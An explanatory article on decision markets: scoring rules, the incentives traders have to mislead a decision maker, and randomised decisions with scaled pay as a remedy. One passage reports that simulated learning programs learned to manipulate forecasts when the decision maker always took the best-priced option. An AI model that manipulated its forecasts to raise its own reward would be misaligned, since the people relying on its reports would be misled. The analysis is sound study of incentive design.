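# Decision markets: when traders gain by misleading the decision maker, and whether an AI could

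## What is a decision market, and how does it pay traders?

A decision market is a set of betting markets, one for each action a decision maker could take. The decision maker uses their prices to choose an action. Suppose a project manager has to hire one of two software developers, A or B, and wants the one more likely to finish the project on time. She opens two markets. In one, people who know the developers bet on whether A will finish on time if hired, and in the other they bet on the same question about B. When trading closes, she compares the two prices and chooses. The example comes from *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, in which Chen, Kash and colleagues study whether the experts in such a market have reason to be honest.

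The proposal relies on the record of prediction markets, which are run for the forecasts their prices give. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) collects some of that record. Orange juice futures improved on government weather forecasts, markets inside Hewlett-Packard beat the company's official printer sales forecasts six times out of eight, and the Iowa Electronic Markets came closer than major opinion polls to the results of US presidential elections in 451 of 596 comparisons. These results are decent evidence that prices can forecast well, but the prices did not determine what would happen next, as they do in a decision market.

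### Contracts, prices and refunds

The basic contract pays one dollar if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. A trader who thinks the event is 70 per cent likely values the contract at 70 cents, so he expects to gain by buying below that price or selling above it. Such trades push the price towards a level at which nobody wants to trade further. Observers read that level as a probability, so a price of 62 cents means a 62 per cent chance.

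A bet on B's punctuality makes sense only if B gets the job, so the hiring question needs a conditional market, which cancels all bets and refunds the money if a stated condition fails. Here the condition is that the manager hires B. A trader who pays 55 cents for the contract on B receives a dollar if B gets the job and finishes on time, nothing if B gets the job and finishes late, and his 55 cents back if the manager hires A. He is betting only on how B would do in the job, so he does not have to guess whom she will choose. The refund also means that he earns nothing from what he knows about the developer she turns down.

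In *Policy Markets*, a short web page from 1996, the economist Robin Hanson showed how to make the same bet without refunds. One contract pays a dollar if the manager hires B, and another pays a dollar if she hires B and B finishes on time. If they trade at 40 cents and 30 cents, the ratio of the prices implies a 75 per cent chance that B finishes on time if hired. A trader who thinks the chance is higher swaps three quarters of a "hired" contract for one "hired and on time" contract. Both are worthless if the manager hires A, so the swap loses him nothing in that case and he again takes no risk on whom she picks.

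### Scoring rules

Hanson points out that if one person knows something about a subject, and everyone else knows that they themselves know nothing, an ordinary market will not reveal the information, because nobody will take the other side of the bet. A market on whether one developer will be on time is likely to have this problem, since perhaps only three colleagues have a view.

A scoring rule is a formula that pays a forecaster according to the forecast and the outcome, and statisticians used it to question single experts before decision markets existed. Suppose the manager pays a forecaster one dollar times the probability he gave to the outcome that occurred. A forecaster who believes the chance of success is 70 per cent expects 58 cents if he says so and 70 cents if he claims to be certain, so the rule rewards exaggeration. A flat fee pays him the same whatever he reports, so he has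 no incentive either to lie or to tell the truth. A scoring rule is strictly proper if reporting one's true belief is the only way to maximise expected pay. The logarithmic rule, which bases pay on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, is strictly proper.

A scoring rule on its own leaves the manager with several forecasts if she asks several people. The fix in Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, is to keep one shared forecast that anyone may replace at any time. Under this arrangement, a market scoring rule, each trader receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. In the logarithmic version:

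pay = b × log (new probability ÷ old probability)

Both probabilities are for the outcome that occurs, and the logarithm is natural. The sponsor sets b, and a larger b increases what a trader can gain or lose from a given change of forecast. A trader gains money if he raised the probability of the outcome that occurs and pays if he lowered it. The scheme works as an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price at which anyone can buy or sell, so a lone expert can trade without a partner.

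### One trade, worked through

Suppose the manager has already hired B, and an ordinary prediction market, with no decision attached, forecasts whether the project will finish on time. The current forecast is 50 per cent, b is $100, and a trader believes that the true chance is 70 per cent. The arithmetic for four trades he could make is as follows.

| New forecast | Pay if on time | Pay if late | Expected pay at a 70% belief |
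|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +$18.23 | −$22.31 | +$6.07 |
| 70% | +$33.65 | −$51.08 | +$8.23 |
| 80% | +$47.00 | −$91.63 | +$5.41 |
| 90% | +$58.78 | −$160.94 | −$7.14 |

He earns the most by reporting his honest forecast. He earns less if he stops short at 60 per cent, and loses money if he overstates to 90 per cent.

Moving the forecast from 50 to 70 per cent amounts to buying about 85 one-dollar contracts for about $51 in all, with the price rising from 50 cents for the first to 70 cents for the last. A trader who believes the probability is 70 per cent values each contract at 70 cents. He expects to make 20 cents on the first and almost nothing on the last, and he would expect to lose money on any more. This is why Wang and Yu (2026), in their tutorial *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets*, describe the best policy as trading until the price equals one's own belief.

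The sponsor pays for this, but its loss is limited. Suppose a second trader moves the forecast from 70 to 90 per cent and the project finishes on time. The first trader receives $33.65 and the second $25.13, for a total of $58.78. A single trader would have earned the same amount by moving the forecast straight from 50 to 90 per cent. Hanson shows that the intermediate forecasts cancel out, so the sponsor's total cost does not grow with the number of traders. With two possible outcomes, an even starting forecast and b at $100, the sponsor can lose at most about $69.

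The logarithmic rule also has a technical advantage when bets are conditional. Hanson proves that, with three or more possible outcomes, it is the only rule that lets someone bet on one event given another without changing the forecast of the condition. If a single market covers both the hiring and the deadline, a bet on whether B would meet the deadline if hired doesn't change the forecast of whether B will be hired.

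According to Wang and Yu, the largest current platforms, Polymarket and the US-regulated exchange Kalshi, instead use order books that match buyers with sellers. The argument about when to stop buying still applies, but a trader there needs to find someone to trade with.

### What the honesty result assumes

The result holds for a trader who is risk neutral, meaning that he cares only about his average winnings. Few people are like this when the sums are large. Wang and Yu describe a cautious car owner who sees a 1 per cent chance that a hurricane will destroy $10,000 of her $20,000 wealth. It is worth her while to pay $125 for full cover, even though she expects it to pay out only $100 on average. Anyone who read her price as a probability would get 1.25 per cent, not the 1 per cent she believes. Hanson's version of the assumption also requires that the value a trader puts on money not depend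 on which event occurs, and the car owner does not meet this condition either. People also trade for reasons other than profiting from what they know. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, note that most markets in contracts of this general type involve some mix of risk sharing, fun and the transmission of information.

A second assumption is that the forecast cannot affect the event, which is reasonable for a market on tomorrow's rain. A decision market violates this assumption by design, because its prices help determine the decision maker's action, and that action determines both what happens and which bets count.

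The proof also treats each trade as if it were the trader's last. Economists call a market myopically incentive compatible if a trader who considers only the present trade does best by reporting honestly. But Chen and colleagues note that a trader who can trade several times may post a false forecast early, let others follow it, and then profit by correcting their mistakes. How much this matters in practice is less clear. Hanson sets the problem aside in a footnote, arguing that if trading reaches a point where nobody expects further changes, the final forecast should be the one each trader would have given under a simple scoring rule. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier proofs that, under certain conditions, such a market eventually pools all the traders' information even when they consider their future trades.

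### From prices to a choice

The manager chooses whom to hire using a decision rule, an announced method for turning the two prices into one hire. Under the max rule, the decision maker always takes the action with the best price, so if the contract on A closes at 66 cents and the contract on B at 74, she hires B. A decision rule may also involve chance. For example, the manager could commit to hiring the better-priced developer nineteen times out of twenty and the other one time in twenty. This rule has full support, meaning that it gives every action a probability above zero. Most people would find the max rule more natural, since the reason for sometimes acting against forecasts one has paid for isn't obvious at first.

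A decision maker can also use the prices as one source of advice among several, without committing to any rule. Traders then have to guess how much the prices will influence the decision.

### Where the idea came from

Hanson first posted the idea on 25 April 1996, using that year's US presidential election as his example. Voters could estimate whether electing Bill Clinton made war more or less likely by comparing two sets of bets on war, one called off if he lost and the other called off if he won. The same year, the Iowa Electronic Markets ran markets on each party's vote share, conditional on whom the Republicans nominated (Berg and Rietz, 2003, *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems*). Hanson set out the general scheme in a 1999 article called "Decision Markets". In a talk of the same name (Hanson, 1999, *Decision Markets*), he applied it to policy by comparing crime with and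 without gun control. He also imagined a public that deferred to the prices and politicians who then had to defer to them in part.

Futarchy is the governance proposal that grew out of this. Voters, through elected representatives, would define and manage a measure of national welfare, and speculators would bet on which policies would raise it. Hahn and Tetlock (2006) quote the basic rule from an early version, under which a proposal becomes law when an approved betting market "clearly estimates" that it would increase expected "GDP+", a measure that adds things like lifespan, leisure and environmental assets to national income. The published version, *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013), works through thirty-three design issues. Looking back after thirty years in *My Best Idea* (2026), Hanson calls decision markets a simple combination of two older ideas, that speculative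 markets are good at pooling information and that information is valuable mainly when it informs a particular decision. He rates their expected impact above that of anything else he has proposed. He acknowledges that organisations willing to try them have been hard to find and that trials have begun to appear only in the last few years, so his estimate is based mostly on theory and on the record of ordinary prediction markets.

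### How it can go wrong

Hanson acknowledged the risks early on, and his slides *Conditional Markets* list several of them. A trader who does not care whom the manager hires may still misreport about one developer so that she picks the other, on whom he has a profitable bet. This is called steering, and Chen and colleagues give the example of an expert who runs down B to get A hired. Decision selection bias can arise without any bad intent, when the manager's choice depends on information that traders lack. The price of a developer "if hired" then differs from what hiring that developer would cause. Price manipulation is trading to move a price for the sake of an outside stake, which is anything the trader gains or loses from the decision or the event apart from the market's own payments. For example, a recruitment agent who earns a fee if B gets the job might bid up the contract on B. Finally,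 a trader may win a bet by changing the outcome, for example by delaying the project, or by influencing the resolution, which is the ruling on which outcome occurred. The resolver, which makes this ruling, can be a person, a data source or a program.

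## Why can a neutral trader profit by misleading the decision maker?

A neutral trader has no stake in whom the manager hires beyond what he earns in the market. In the worked trade on B's deadline, the trader earned the most by reporting his true belief, but the manager had already hired B. In a decision market, his forecast also helps determine which of his bets will count, and this gives him a second way to make money.

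### The hiring example

Chen and colleagues use the two developers to illustrate the problem. The market gives A a 60 per cent chance of finishing on time and B an 80 per cent chance. The last trader to arrive believes the true chances are 70 per cent for A and 80 per cent for B, so he has new information about A but none about B. The manager uses the max rule.

If he is honest, he raises A to 70 per cent and leaves B alone. The manager hires B, the market on A refunds his bet, and he earns nothing. Suppose he also sells contracts on B until its price falls to 69 per cent. Now the manager hires A, so his bet on A counts, and the market on B cancels the sales with which he pushed its price down. Under the logarithmic rule with b at 1, he expects to earn

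0.7 × log (0.7 ÷ 0.6) + 0.3 × log (0.3 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.022

With b at $100, as in the earlier example, the trader gains $2.16 by misleading the manager. By the trader's own estimate, this lowers the project's chance of finishing on time from 80 to 70 per cent.

| What the trader does | Final price of A | Final price of B | Who gets the job | Chance of finishing on time | His expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
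| Reports honestly | 70% | 80% | B | 80% | $0 |
| Corrects A and runs down B | 70% | 69% | A | 70% | +$2.16 |
| Talks up A until it passes B | 81% | 80% | A | 70% | −$1.33 |

The last row shows why he has to lie about B in this case. If he exaggerates A's chances, the scoring rule penalises him, because A's market pays out. He loses nothing by lying about B, since the manager's choice cancels that market.

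The honest trader's correction was no use to the manager, since A was still the worse candidate, so arguably he deserved nothing. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives a second example, in which the correction would be useful. A company is choosing between solar and wind energy. The market puts the chance of a profit at two thirds for solar and two fifths for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a one third chance. The company needs to know this, because at current prices it will choose solar, the worse investment.

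If the trader reports only what he knows about solar, the company switches to wind, the solar market refunds his bet, and he earns nothing for saving the company from a mistake. If he also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar and he expects to gain 2/9 of a point under the quadratic rule, another strictly proper scoring rule. He profits by betting that solar will fail, a bet that counts only if the company invests in solar.

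A trader can also steer the decision by overstating an action's chances. Othman and Sandholm (2010), who first formalised the problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, give an example that Chen and Kash (2011) retell in *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*. The market gives one action an 80 per cent chance of success and another 30 per cent, while the trader believes the chances are 80 and 75. If he reports honestly, he earns nothing, because the decision maker still takes the first action. If he raises the second to 81 per cent, the decision maker takes it. Under the logarithmic rule with b at $100, he then expects to earn about $42, because 81 per cent is much closer to his true estimate than 30 per cent was. That is about a dollar less than he would expect from reporting 75 per cent if the decision maker took the second action anyway.

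Chen and Kash call this manipulation "safe" because, if later trades lead the decision maker to choose the first action after all, the market refunds the manipulator's bet and he loses nothing. The false price may also last. A later trader with the same beliefs gains nothing by moving the second action back to 75 per cent, because the decision maker would then choose the first action and the market would refund that trader's bet too.

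### A lone expert prefers predictable actions

Othman and Sandholm began with a simpler case that has no market, in which a decision maker consults one expert and pays him by a scoring rule. In their example, which Hudson (2024) repeats in *Joint Scoring Rules*, one action succeeds half the time and the other a quarter of the time. The expert knows these probabilities, and the decision maker scores him by the logarithmic rule. These scores are negative, and closer to zero is better.

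If the trader is honest, the decision maker takes the better action, and the trader's expected score is log 0.5, or about −0.69. If he claims that the better action has only a 20 per cent chance of success, the decision maker takes the other one, whose 25 per cent chance he reported honestly. His expected score is then 0.25 × log 0.25 + 0.75 × log 0.75, or about −0.56. Lying raises his expected score but halves the decision maker's chance of success, from 50 to 25 per cent.

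A neutral trader can profit by misleading the decision maker when the worse action is easier to forecast. Under the logarithmic rule, an honest expert's expected score is lowest for an event with even odds and rises as the probability approaches zero or one. The expected score is about −0.67 for an action that succeeds 60 per cent of the time and about −0.33 for one that succeeds 10 per cent of the time. An expert who cares only about his score would therefore prefer a project that will almost certainly fail to one that will probably work.

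A market scoring rule removes the motive to steer the decision maker toward predictable actions, because it subtracts the score of the previous forecast. A trader who agrees with the current price of an action earns nothing from it, however predictable its outcome is. He stands to earn the most from the action whose price is furthest from his own belief, so he wants the decision maker to take that action.

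These motives can favour different choices. In the hiring example, a lone expert who believes the chances are 70 per cent for A and 80 per cent for B expects a score of about −0.61 if the manager hires A and −0.50 if she hires B. He has no reason to lie, because B is both the better and the more predictable choice. A market trader with the same beliefs, however, wants her to hire A. A manager who replaces a single adviser with a market exchanges a bias towards predictable projects for a bias towards projects whose earlier price was badly wrong.

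### What the theorems rule out

Othman and Sandholm proved that examples like these also arise under scoring rules other than the logarithmic one. Their result for a single expert concerns symmetric scoring rules, which stay the same if the outcomes swap labels. The logarithmic rule is symmetric, since a forecaster earns the same for giving 80 per cent to success and seeing success as for giving 80 per cent to failure and seeing failure.

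The result also uses a weaker standard of honesty than strict properness. If the decision rule involves no randomness, no scoring rule can be strictly proper, even with one expert, because his forecasts for the rejected actions are never scored. Othman and Sandholm therefore used quasi-strict properness, which means that the expert never gains by lying and always loses by lying about an action that the decision maker then takes. He can still lie about a rejected action without losing anything, as long as the lie doesn't change the choice.

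They prove that no symmetric scoring rule is quasi-strictly proper under the max rule. For the expert to want the decision maker to take the best action, his expected score must always rise with the chance of success. Under a symmetric rule, he expects the same score from an honest forecast of 25 per cent as from one of 75 per cent, and a lower score from 50 per cent. So if he believes one action has a 25 per cent chance of success and another has a 50 per cent chance, he will prefer that the decision maker take the worse one.

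Othman and Sandholm give an asymmetric rule that can solve the lone expert's problem. It pays 2p − p² if the action succeeds and −p² if it fails, where p is the reported chance of success. An honest expert expects p², which rises steadily with p. In the example with chances of 50 and 25 per cent, he expects 0.25 from honesty and about 0.06 from steering the decision maker to the worse action. She must say which outcome she prefers, which is easy for a project deadline, but Hudson considers it a serious obstacle when there are many outcomes to rank.

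Even this rule fails in a market. If the hiring market used it, a trader who corrected a developer's price would expect to earn the square of the correction, provided the manager hired that developer. That is 0.01 for A and nothing for B, so he would still push B's price down to get A hired. Othman and Sandholm proved that under the max rule no scoring rule, symmetric or not, gives every trader in a decision market a strict incentive to be honest, even if each considers only the current trade.

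A neutral trader can profit by misleading the decision maker because the market subtracts the previous forecast's score from his own. In an ordinary prediction market he can't affect which forecast he is compared with, but in a decision market he influences which action is chosen, and he earns more if the previous forecast for that action was bad. Suppose the best action is priced correctly and another, almost as good, is priced far too low. By slightly exaggerating the second action's value, the trader can raise its price just above the first's and earn nearly the whole reward for correcting it. If the two actions are close enough in value, this is profitable under any of the usual rules that reward accuracy.

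Chen and colleagues extended the impossibility result to every decision rule without full support. Suppose the final prices leave a third developer, C, with no chance of the job, and consider two traders who agree about everything except C. The manager will never see C's work, so each trader's expected earnings from a given report don't depend on his beliefs about C. One of their two honest reports must have an expected payoff at least as high as the other's. The trader with the other report could copy it without lowering his expected earnings, so honesty is not his only best policy.

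This argument proves less than the hiring example, in which a trader makes money by lying. It shows only that some trader has no strict reason to be honest. Chen and colleagues also prove the converse, that with full support a suitable payment rule makes honesty the only best policy, though the manager must then sometimes hire the developer she likes less.

Recent work still treats the result as a limit on scoring. According to *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), scoring breaks down when the decision maker always follows the advice and sees only the outcome of the chosen action, because the advice then determines which evidence is available to score it. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) leaves out the conditions when it credits Othman and Sandholm with proving that no strictly proper pairing of a scoring rule and a decision rule exists. They proved this only for decision rules that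 leave nothing to chance, and strictly proper pairings do exist for rules that give every action some chance of being chosen (full support). The same paragraph of that paper then describes how random choice avoids the problem.

### When steering stops paying

The theorems show that lying is profitable under some combinations of prices and beliefs, but not how common those combinations are. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* (Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel, 2017) identifies two features that the motive requires: the market must cancel some of the bets, and the prices must affect which bets it cancels. Every decision market has both, but a trader's main disagreement with the market must also be about a candidate who wouldn't be hired if he traded honestly. If he thinks B's chance is 90 per cent instead of 80 and agrees with the price of A, he expects to earn $3.67 by trading honestly,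 because the manager hires B anyway. In many cases a trader's news will be of this kind, but I know of no estimate of the proportion.

 

The trader also needs the false price to last until the market closes. In the hiring example, suppose another trader arrives after him and moves B back to 80 per cent. The manager hires B, so the first trader's sales of B, which were meant to cost him nothing, now count. With b at $100, he expects to lose $3.07 on them. Lowering B's price is therefore worthwhile only if he is at least 59 per cent sure that the manager will hire A. The example is usually stated with him trading last, which removes this risk. The overstatement in Othman and Sandholm's market example doesn't carry the same risk, so it is more worrying.

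Chen and Kash point out that a trader has no motive to mislead the manager if he believes the market will end up at the right prices whatever he does. He then takes the manager's choice as given and does best by reporting honestly. That belief is reasonable early on in a busy market, but much less so just before the close. Disagreement among traders also helps. In the market stuck at 80 and 81 per cent, a newcomer who believes the chances are 79 and 74 has a reason to correct at least one of the prices.

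The calculations also assume a risk-neutral trader. The bet on A is worth $2.16 on average, but it pays $15.42 if A finishes on time and loses $28.77 if A is late, so a cautious person might well decline it. But caution is a poor safeguard because it also discourages honest corrections of the same size.

It is hard to know how often steering happens in real markets, because once the manager has hired A, nobody finds out how B would have done, and a price of 69 per cent looks like an ordinary opinion. An experimenter who sets the true odds can compare prices with them. In online experiments by Teschner and colleagues, lone traders steered to a limited extent and stopped when a second trader was present.

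## Does choosing at random make honesty pay, and what does it cost?

A neutral trader can safely push B's price below A's because the manager then hires A and cancels every bet on B. If she sometimes hired the developer with the worse price, he could lose money on those bets. But this risk alone doesn't make him honest. Suppose the manager hires the better-priced developer nineteen times out of twenty and the other one time in twenty, and pays traders as before, with b at $100. If the trader honestly raises A from 60 to 70 per cent, his bet counts one time in twenty and he expects to earn 11 cents. If he also lowers B from 80 to 69 per cent, his bet on A counts nineteen times out of twenty, and he expects to earn $1.90 after subtracting his expected loss on B.

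### Scaling up the pay for unlikely choices

Chen and colleagues solve this by changing how traders are paid as well as how the manager chooses. They divide each score by the probability with which the manager chose the action. If she hires a developer who had a 5 per cent chance of the job, every score in that developer's market is multiplied by twenty, but if the developer had a 95 per cent chance, scores rise by only about a twentieth.

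Write d(A) and d(B) for the probabilities of hiring A and B. Write "gain on A" for what the trader would expect to earn from his trade on A if the manager were certain to hire A, and likewise for B. Then:

expected pay = d(A) × (gain on A ÷ d(A)) + d(B) × (gain on B ÷ d(B))

expected pay = gain on A + gain on B

The probabilities cancel, so the trader expects the same pay as if he had traded in two ordinary prediction markets, one on each developer, that always paid out. A strictly proper scoring rule makes honesty his best strategy in each. He can still change the manager's choice by lying, but doing so no longer earns him anything.

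The table shows the hiring example again, with b at $100. In the last column, the manager hires the better-priced developer 95 per cent of the time and scales the pay.

| What the trader does | Better-priced developer | Expected pay, max rule | Expected pay, random choice with scaled pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly (A 70%, B 80%) | B | $0 | +$2.16 |
| Corrects A and runs down B to 69% | A | +$2.16 | −$0.91 |
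| Moves both to about 75%, with A just ahead | A | +$1.52 | +$0.82 |
| Talks up A to 81% | A | −$1.33 | −$1.33 |

Honestly correcting A now earns him $2.16 (0.022 with b at 1), although the manager will probably hire B. Pushing B down to 69 per cent costs him $3.07 on average. Even the smallest cut that puts B behind A, to just under 70 per cent, costs $2.57, or about 0.026 with b at 1. These averages are the same whichever developer is the favourite in the end.

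Chen and colleagues compare the manager to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam paper. If students know which question he is likely to mark, they neglect the others. If he might mark any question and gives more weight to the ones he rarely marks, each student's expected mark is the same as if he had marked the whole paper, so they work equally hard on every question.

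Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, tested the scheme on simulated traders. In each round a decision maker chose between two urns, each with either one third or two thirds red balls, and wanted one with two thirds. Several learning programs each saw some private evidence about the urns, revised the forecasts in turn, and adjusted their strategies according to what they earned. With random choice and scaled pay, they quickly learned to report accurately, and the group learned as efficiently as a single program that saw all the evidence. When the decision maker always took the best-priced urn, the programs learned to manipulate the forecasts, though the decisions were often surprisingly good anyway. Wang and Pfeiffer built the programs to maximise their average score on each report, as the proof assumes traders do. The simulation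 is therefore evidence that such traders can find the honest strategy by trial and error, but it is only weak evidence about how people would behave.

### Why every action needs a chance

The manager can't get the same result from a rule that sometimes excludes an action. As with developer C, a trader's beliefs about someone who has no chance of the job can't affect the trader's expected pay, so the trader has no strict reason to report them honestly. Scaled pay works for any rule with full support, meaning one that gives every action a probability above zero. Together, these two results establish the theorem of Chen and colleagues that a strictly proper decision market exists if and only if the decision rule has full support.

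To meet this condition, the rule must give every action some chance of being chosen at every combination of final prices. A manager who says she will drop any candidate whose price falls below 20 per cent breaks it, although this would be a sensible way to draw up a shortlist. With a single expert, some rules can exclude an action after certain forecasts and still reward honesty. But Chen and colleagues show that a tiny change to any such forecast gives every action a chance again, and they doubt that this exception is of practical use.

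They also show that if pay varies smoothly with the forecast, every strictly proper payment rule for a decision market must make the amount at stake on an action vary inversely with the probability of choosing it.

### What the manager stands to lose

The scaling is expensive for the sponsor when one of the probabilities in the decision rule is small. In an ordinary logarithmic market with two outcomes and an even opening forecast, the sponsor can lose at most 0.69 × b. Scaling raises this limit to 0.69 × b divided by the smallest probability in the decision rule, which is about 69 × b if that probability is 1 per cent.

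| Smallest probability of being hired | Most the manager can lose, with b at $100 |
|---|---|
| 50% | $139 |
| 10% | $693 |
| 5% | $1,386 |
| 1% | $6,931 |
| 0.1% | $69,315 |

In the worst case, traders become almost certain that A will be late, the manager gives A a 1 per cent chance of being chosen, the draw selects A, and A is late. She then owes the traders $6,931 for predicting the delay. Chen and colleagues state as a corollary that if a strictly proper market lets the probability of some action approach zero, the sponsor's possible loss has no upper limit.

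On average the manager pays the same whatever probabilities she uses to choose a developer. If both markets open at 50 per cent and close, correctly, at 70 for A and 80 for B, she expects to pay traders $27.50. Under the max rule, with honest traders, she would expect to pay $19.27, because she would reward only the forecasts about B. The extra $8.23 pays for forecasts about A, whom she will probably not hire.

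She can also start from a budget and work out the probabilities. Chen and colleagues divide the most she could owe on each action at the final prices, before scaling, by the budget. This gives the smallest probability she can afford for that action, and her favourite gets whatever probability is left over. At the closing prices above, she could owe at most $33.65 on A and $47.00 on B, so with a budget of $1,000 she can hire A as rarely as 3.4 per cent of the time. She would need $3,365 to get this down to 1 per cent. No set of probabilities fits a budget below $80.65. The formula gives zero probability to an action whose price ends where it started, so she would also need to set a small minimum probability.

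### Keeping a promise to choose badly

Choosing at random also means the manager sometimes hires the wrong person. In the example, hiring A one time in twenty lowers the project's chance of finishing on time only from 80 to 79.5 per cent, whereas a successful lie under the max rule lowers it to 70. Random choice is therefore better for her if lies would otherwise succeed more than one time in twenty.

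Choosing at random is harder to justify when one of the options would be a disaster. A company may be willing to risk a slower developer to keep its traders honest, but it should not launch a product it believes to be dangerous, even one time in a hundred. Having more options also makes the manager pass over her favourite more often. With ten candidates and a 1 per cent minimum chance for each, she does so 9 per cent of the time.

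It is also doubtful whether she would go through with it. Once trading closes, she has her forecasts and gains nothing more by hiring A. Chen and colleagues call the idea that she would do so "simply not credible" and think decision markets probably need a more credible mechanism before they can be used in practice. If traders expect her to overrule every unwelcome draw, the steering problem returns in full. In the hiring example, the trader does better by being honest only if he thinks she will honour such a draw at least about six times in ten. A public draw or a binding contract would help to persuade him. An outsider who sees her hire the favourite can't tell whether there was a real chance she would hire anyone else.

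Hanson thinks that random decisions would effectively cure decision selection bias but seem to sacrifice a lot. In *Decision Selection Bias* he suggests a version for futarchy that sacrifices less, which is to reject at random about 5 per cent of the proposals that the market would otherwise have adopted. This never forces anyone to adopt a proposal that the market would have rejected. But it doesn't meet the full-support condition, because a proposal with a bad price still has no chance of adoption, and a trader whose good news isn't enough to get it adopted earns nothing by reporting it.

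Traders don't need to know the exact probabilities in advance. The pay formula uses the probabilities that apply after the last trade, which only the last trader can work out, but these cancel out in each trader's expected pay. Chen and colleagues point out that the manager need not even fix a rule beforehand. She can look at the final prices, choose any probabilities above zero, make the draw and scale the pay to match. But she does have to choose actual numbers, because the formula divides by the probability of the option drawn. She can't apply it if she treats the prices as one source of advice and then uses her judgement.

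### Cautious traders and small budgets

The cancellation works only if traders are risk-neutral, which is much less plausible once the payoffs are scaled up. If A has a 5 per cent chance of being hired, the trader's correction of A earns $308 or loses $575 when A is hired, instead of earning $15.42 or losing $28.77. Nineteen times out of twenty, A isn't hired and he neither gains nor loses. His average gain is still $2.16.

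Suppose he has $1,000 and values money by the logarithm of his wealth, a common way to model caution. In the ordinary market he would raise A from 60 to about 69 per cent, close to his belief of 70. In the scaled market he would stop at about 63. A manager who makes bad choices less often therefore learns less about the actions she is unlikely to take.

A cautious trader also cares whom the decision maker hires. For the same average gain, he prefers a bet that usually counts, which gives him some reason to steer her choice again. The reason is weak in this example, because making B look worse would cost him more than the added safety is worth.

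Small budgets cause a similar problem for traders who aren't cautious. The trader must be able to cover his possible loss, so with $100 he could move A only from 60 to about 62 per cent. *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* (2012) proposes a remedy for ordinary prediction markets. Each trader deposits a budget and states a belief, and the market moves the forecast part of the way towards that belief. The paper proves that traders then do best by reporting both truthfully, and the sponsor's loss is still limited. The method gives small traders a reason to be honest, but it doesn't make their trades larger.

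### Contracts instead of scores

Most traders are used to buying contracts and have never used a scoring rule. Chen and colleagues left open how to turn their scheme into contracts, because the natural versions have payouts that vary or large costs up front. In the design from Wang and Pfeiffer's *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), a contract on A finishing on time pays one dollar divided by the probability of hiring A, if the manager hires A and A finishes on time. At a 5 per cent chance of hiring A, that is $20. All other contracts pay nothing, and nobody gets a refund. Wang and Pfeiffer prove that a trader who moves the prices by a given amount then has the same expected pay as under scaled scores.

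That pay is distributed very differently. To move A from 60 to 70 per cent, the trader buys about 44 contracts for $28.77.

| What happens | Chance, on his beliefs | Pay with scaled scores | Pay with contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager hires B | 95% | $0 | −$28.77 |
| Manager hires A, who is on time | 3.5% | +$308.30 | +$854.90 |
| Manager hires A, who is late | 1.5% | −$575.36 | −$28.77 |
| Average | | +$2.16 | +$2.16 |

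With contracts, he can lose only what he has already paid, so nobody has to collect money from him afterwards. But he loses it 96.5 per cent of the time, usually because the manager hired someone else. In an ordinary conditional market, by contrast, a bet on the developer she turns down costs nothing.

The risk moves to the manager, and contracts make it harder to limit. A trader can buy one contract on A being on time and one on A being late. Together they cost a dollar, leave the prices unchanged, and pay $20 if she hires A, whether or not A is on time. The pair is a fair lottery ticket, and traders can buy as many as they like, so no sum she sets aside in advance is certain to cover what she might owe. An earlier abstract, *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020), called this exposure an inevitable trade-off of running a decision market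 in practice.

Wang and Pfeiffer offer two ways to limit it. The manager could require traders to express their views only by selling her contracts. She would then know her largest possible loss beforehand, but traders would again owe money if things went badly. Alternatively, an outside insurer could take the other side of the lottery for a fee. The fee would add to the cost of the scheme, but it might be worth paying if the insurance let the manager reduce the chance of a bad choice.

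Like the scoring version, the contract design requires traders to trust that the decision rule gives every option some chance of being chosen, though they don't need to know the rule itself. If the manager never meant to hire A, a trader with scaled scores only wastes his time, but a trader who bought contracts on A loses everything he paid for them.

### Traders who return, and traders with a stake

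Scaled pay does not stop a trader who can trade more than once from misleading the others first and correcting them later. Ordinary prediction markets can still pool everyone's information in the end, and Chen and colleagues argue that the proofs of this carry over to scaled decision markets if each trader's information about one action has no bearing on the others. That condition holds for a trader who has seen developer A miss deadlines, but not for one who knows that the client will deliver the specifications late, because this affects both developers. Chen and colleagues leave open the second case, which is probably common.

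Outside stakes are a more serious gap, because Chen and colleagues exclude them from the start. Suppose the trader in the hiring example also collects a fee if the manager hires A. He can put A ahead by moving both prices to about 75 per cent, which earns him $1.34 less than honesty would and raises A's chance of the job from 5 to 95 per cent. Any fee above about $1.50 makes this profitable. Chen and colleagues mention Craig Boutilier, who designed payments that compensate an expert for decisions he dislikes, so that he becomes indifferent to which decision is made. In Boutilier's model, however, the decision doesn't affect the event that the expert forecasts, and the decision maker would presumably need to know what the stake is worth.

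A larger b makes the lie more expensive, but it also raises the manager's possible loss in proportion. With b at $10,000, the fee would have to exceed about $149 for the lie to pay. If the less favoured developer has a one in twenty chance of being chosen, the manager could lose up to about $139,000.

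## Do conditional prices show what an action would cause?

Random choice with scaled pay deals with traders who gain by lying, but a conditional price can mislead the manager even if every trader is honest. Suppose everyone agrees that A has a 75 per cent chance of finishing on time. B is equally likely to have a 90 per cent chance or a 40 per cent chance, which makes 65 per cent overall. After trading closes, the manager will phone B's last employer and hire B only if the reference is good, which would mean B's chance is 90 per cent. Bets on B count only if she hires B, so honest traders will pay 90 cents for the contract. The manager sees 90 for B and 75 for A. If she relies on these prices, skips the phone call and hires B, the chance of finishing on time is only 65 per cent.

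The 25-point gap is decision selection bias. Traders have correctly estimated how B would do given that she chooses B, but her choosing B would be evidence in B's favor. She needs an estimate of what hiring B would cause.

### News and causes

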